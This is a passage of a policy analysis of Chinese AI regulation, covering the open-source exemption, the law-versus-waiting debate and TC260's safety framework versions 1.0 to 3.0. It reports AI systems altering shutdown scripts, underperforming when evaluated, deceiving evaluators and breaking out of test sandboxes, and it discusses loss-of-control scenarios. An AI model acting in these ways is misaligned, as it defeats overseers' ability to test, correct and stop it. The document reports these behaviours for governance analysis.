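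The argument for exempting open source is that developers who give their work away earn nothing from it and cannot control what others do with it. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University gave this explanation in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a state television report on a Supreme People's Court opinion of 7 September 2026. Cheng (程, 2026) reports in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that the opinion lets courts clear developers who offer some code modules free as open source and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. It is unclear whether a model's complete weights would count as "code modules".

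This reasoning works well for a volunteer who shares a programming tool. But the developer of the virus model can't control it after release, which is a strong reason to require tests beforehand. A law could keep most of the exemption's benefit by removing it only for models above a capability threshold.

### Waiting or legislating

Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive law for now. One said that conditions were "not ripe", and both raised the concern that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the academy that produced the model law, argued in more detail for regulating one field at a time. Zhi said that uses of AI differ so much that a single law might contain only empty principles, while narrow rules and court cases provide experience for a better law later. Zhi also wants legislation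 to put innovation first and remove legal obstacles to the industry's growth.

Other scholars think the scattered rules are themselves the problem. *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (Wang 王, 2026) argues that they leave some matters unregulated and make companies answer to several regulators on others. An editor's note to *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a symposium that included contributors to both early drafts, already called faster legislation the mainstream academic view, though the law's aims and contents remained in dispute. By October 2026, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong 钟, 2026) described a preliminary consensus that China should neither expect one law to cover everything nor let the technology advance without rules.

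The objection that a law would be too rigid applies less to these drafts than to one with fixed technical limits. The agency proposed in the academy's draft would regularly update its negative list, and the Nanjing draft leaves almost all details to regulations that ministries can revise. But this flexibility creates uncertainty, because a law could pass without a threshold and protect nobody until a regulator set one.

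Delay does more harm with frontier risks than with most of the problems Chinese regulators deal with. A regulator can still order a company to label its videos next year, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. A law would also make penalties matter to large companies, because the top fine in both early drafts is at least 500 times the 100,000-yuan maximum in the 2022 algorithm rules. But a law would do little about frontier risks if it exempted the models that cause concern. The Zhang draft excludes "AI scientific research activities" as well as free open-source AI, and a laboratory could try to use the research exemption to shield a model it has not released.

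Zhi suggests a more modest step for the next three to five years: moving algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking legislation. This would give the existing system more authority and could bring larger fines. It would not extend the system to unreleased models or specialised biological tools unless lawmakers also changed what triggers registration.

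## TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document, is probably the fullest official Chinese account of frontier risks. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the CAC. The framework covers dangers that TC260 left out of its registration standard, such as AI that escapes human control, but companies do not have to follow it to launch a product.

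### How the framework works

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) first lists risks, some from the technology itself, such as biased training data, and others from how people use it. It then describes technical countermeasures, which a table at the end matches to the risks. After that, it proposes governance measures for the state and industry and gives guidelines for developers, service providers and users. Later versions keep this basic design.

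Developers can ignore the framework without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may still use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products, and that companies may win users' trust by following it.

The framework could also matter in court. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under the Supreme People's Court's September opinion, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. A judge deciding what a careful provider would have done might well look at a framework that the regulator endorsed.

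However, the framework's provisions would become binding mainly through standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the framework with voluntary AI guidance from the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulation much faster.

### Version 1.0: clear warnings, vague remedies

The framework's first version warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It covers cyberattacks twice, as a general abuse of AI and as the design of cyber weapons that can find and exploit flaws in many targets. It also describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans.

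Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called the framework a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That description fits its list of risks, but the countermeasures TC260 matched to those risks are much weaker.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Technical countermeasure matched to it |
|---|---|
| Use of AI for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs |
| Help with weapons, including cyber weapons | Limit services to their intended scope, remove features that people might abuse, and trace how customers use the system |
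| AI becoming uncontrollable | Equip AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls |

The last of these measures, on emergency controls, applies to systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health. Its scope therefore depends on where an organisation uses a system rather than on what the system can do. If a model copied itself out of a laboratory's servers, the measure would not apply unless the model was already in use in one of those sectors. TC260 also does not explain what the emergency controls should be or how anyone would check that they work on a system that resists them.

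The measures in the cyberattack entry sensibly protect a model against tampering, but they don't protect a hospital or bank that someone attacks with the model's help. The weapons measures address their risk better, but only when a company runs its model on its own servers.

A more concrete measure is that developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Oddly, the table lists this under data leaks and improper training data, not under weapons.

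Version 1.0 also proposes that the state register AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and require safety protection from design onwards. This would change China's binding rules considerably, because registration would depend on a system's capability instead of its influence on public opinion. Such a rule could cover unreleased models. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold.

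Under the guidelines, developers should run regular safety evaluations and write detailed reports, but they define the objectives themselves and there is no pass mark. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities, but the guidelines for developers include no such recommendation, so an incident inside a laboratory before launch could go unreported. Developers should also be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Version 1.0 does not specify when they should stop training a model or hold back its release.

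### Version 2.0: more detail on weapons and open models

TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 of the framework together. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories contributed. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes are a finer classification of risks and a new system for grading them.

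The grading system is based on how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. TC260 wanted sector regulators to adapt the grading to their own fields. This is more practical than a single list of warnings, because a bank regulator and a health regulator need different rules. The grading is less useful for an unreleased model, since two of the three factors describe how people use it.

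Version 1.0 already covered weapons misuse, and version 2.0 expanded on it. Version 2.0 warns that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It adds that extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model searches outside documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer call this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training.

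Yet one of the countermeasures they quote is still to remove weapons data from the training set. That does little against retrieval, because a model can find a dangerous paper after training. Countering retrieval would require controlling what the model can search or what it passes on.

According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model can spread to the many products built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models of their own. Its countermeasure was to strengthen assessment of how these flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The measure addresses flaws passed on by accident but not criminals who deliberately retrain a model to help with attacks.

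The framework's passage on loss of control became more specific. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a new scenario in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources and seeks power. TC260 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

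This time, some of the framework's remedies addressed the danger directly. It recommended that people keep final decision-making authority at critical stages, and that developers consider circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. A circuit breaker cuts off a system when a warning condition occurs. How useful it is depends on whether the condition is well chosen and whether the system can disable the breaker.

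### Version 3.0: from future danger to reported incidents

By September 2026, TC260 no longer treated loss of control as only a future possibility. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with the observation that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which models help make better models. It adds that people should watch carefully whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

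Version 1.0 listed uncontrollable AI under "ethical risks". Version 3.0 still warns that AI could break away from human control in the long run, but it lists related behaviours among the safety problems of models themselves: taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing instructions.

TC260 supports this with reported incidents. Some models altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The text names no models, but AsiaOne reports two cases that show why the subject had become urgent. OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past a British government testing sandbox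 in August.

These incidents matter for the rules because safety tests usually rely on a model's answers, which are less informative if the model can recognise the test and behave differently. TC260 describes such behaviour as a challenge to the validity of safety evaluations.

TC260 also covers cyber risks more fully. An attacker can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language. An agent with a legitimate task may also decide by itself to attack another system to finish the task. In that case, the developer has no malicious user to block, so TC260 counts autonomous attacks as a separate risk.

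Much of the new material on agents is more routine. The main text covers stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals, compromised tools and corrupted memories, and Appendix 2 adds a nine-page risk management framework for agents. The material resembles TC260's earlier 90-page study of agents, in which Concordia AI counted 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action. Good control over an agent's permissions protects against ordinary hacking and would also limit the damage from an agent that stops following instructions.

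TC260 now states the central difficulty with open models, which is that others can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms and the developer can't repair every copy. A presenter for CCTV News (央视新闻) said that version 3.0 also specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. Such prohibitions apply to a model's users but don't settle whether a developer should publish a dangerous model.

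#### Thresholds, tests, reports and stopping

Version 3.0 keeps the grading system and sets out its principles in Appendix 1. The general principles list the same kinds of factor as before (setting, level of intelligence and scale of use) and call for safety measures that match the grade. They do not set a capability level at which a developer must take a particular step.

Two people from organisations that helped draft the framework gave rather different impressions of testing in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that regular specialist testing still needed to be set up for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails.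 Li may have been describing the intended system more than current practice. Without regular guardrail tests, regulators would have trouble knowing whether a determined user could get past a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

The principle on preventing loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Another principle commits to timely action against risks to human survival and development. Neither states a condition for halting development or release. The framework is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to measure a model against a threshold, run a test, report an incident, or stop development or release.

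The CAC itself warned about loss of control and biological risks shortly before version 3.0 appeared. Concordia AI covered the warning on 10 September, and *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) cites a Chinese news report of 1 September to show that the CAC recognized both risks. This makes it less likely that the framework's warnings came only from technical experts whom the regulator ignored.

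Version 3.0 may be partly intended for foreign readers. Concordia AI's brief of 23 September presented it as a clue to China's position before President Xi met President Trump, and TC260 published the text in Chinese and English. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers, partly because it was released during China's annual cybersecurity week. TC260 released version 3.0 during the same event in 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

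### From the framework to standards

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, including possible standards on loss of control and cyber misuse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) treated the plan's inclusion of frontier risks as one of the main developments of those months. However, listing a standard commits TC260 to very little, since it may start with others or never write that one.

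The emergency guidelines of September 2025 explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but Concordia AI found that they give frontier risks little explicit attention. A country would need procedures like these if a model escaped, but an organisation using them would have to work out for itself what warning signs to look for and how to contain the model.

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9. Most of this work had previously been done by a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia AI on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. At the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

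The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April are more conventional. Concordia AI lists six:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Neither loss of control nor biological misuse has its own entry. The work on guardrails could include refusing requests about pathogens, and the work on agents could include reliable shutdown. Whether these are covered will depend on the tests in the finished standards. TC260 had not yet updated its 2025 standards plan to match version 2.0, and Concordia AI thought the update might be one of the new group's first tasks.

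Ten days after publishing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft the grading standard. More than six months later, grading was still on the list of work to do.

### Do the frameworks predict rules?

Version 1.0 of the framework proposed visible and hidden labels on AI output, and a year later they were compulsory. A neighbouring proposal was to register systems above a capability threshold, but no binding rule had introduced this by late 2026. The deep synthesis rules already required some labels, so the framework may have recorded a decision that regulators were about to make anyway. Including a subject in the framework shows that the subject is acceptable to the CAC, but is weak evidence that a rule will follow.

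The late-2025 report from the China Academy of Information Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, helps to explain why officials might leave frontier risks for later. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority and proposed setting priorities by three variables, including the severity and likelihood of harm. Concordia AI notes that CAICT has a central role in standards, safety evaluations and companies' voluntary commitments, and one of its experts is now a vice-chair of WG9. CAICT's view is therefore likely to influence what the group writes first.

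But the ranking rests on an estimate of likelihood, and the incidents in version 3.0 are a reason to raise that estimate. CAICT had itself added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026. Concordia AI welcomed the change but pointed out that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects. The first results, for agents on users' own devices, showed that many systems still did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

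Lee is more doubtful that frontier risks will shape policy. Lee accepts that the CAC recognises them, but argues that the people who work on these risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. Lee also argues that companies worry more about breaking content rules than about future capability thresholds, because a violation can endanger their business now.

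An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the government had put AI safety much higher on its agenda but had not made up its mind. That fits the record better than either strong reading. The CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. AsiaOne reports that these bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk.

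The framework's warnings will probably become firm requirements first for agents. Agents already cause data leaks and security failures that Chinese regulators know how to handle, so officials can justify rules without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. They can't point to similar everyday problems to justify testing whether models give help with pathogens, or limiting models that improve themselves.
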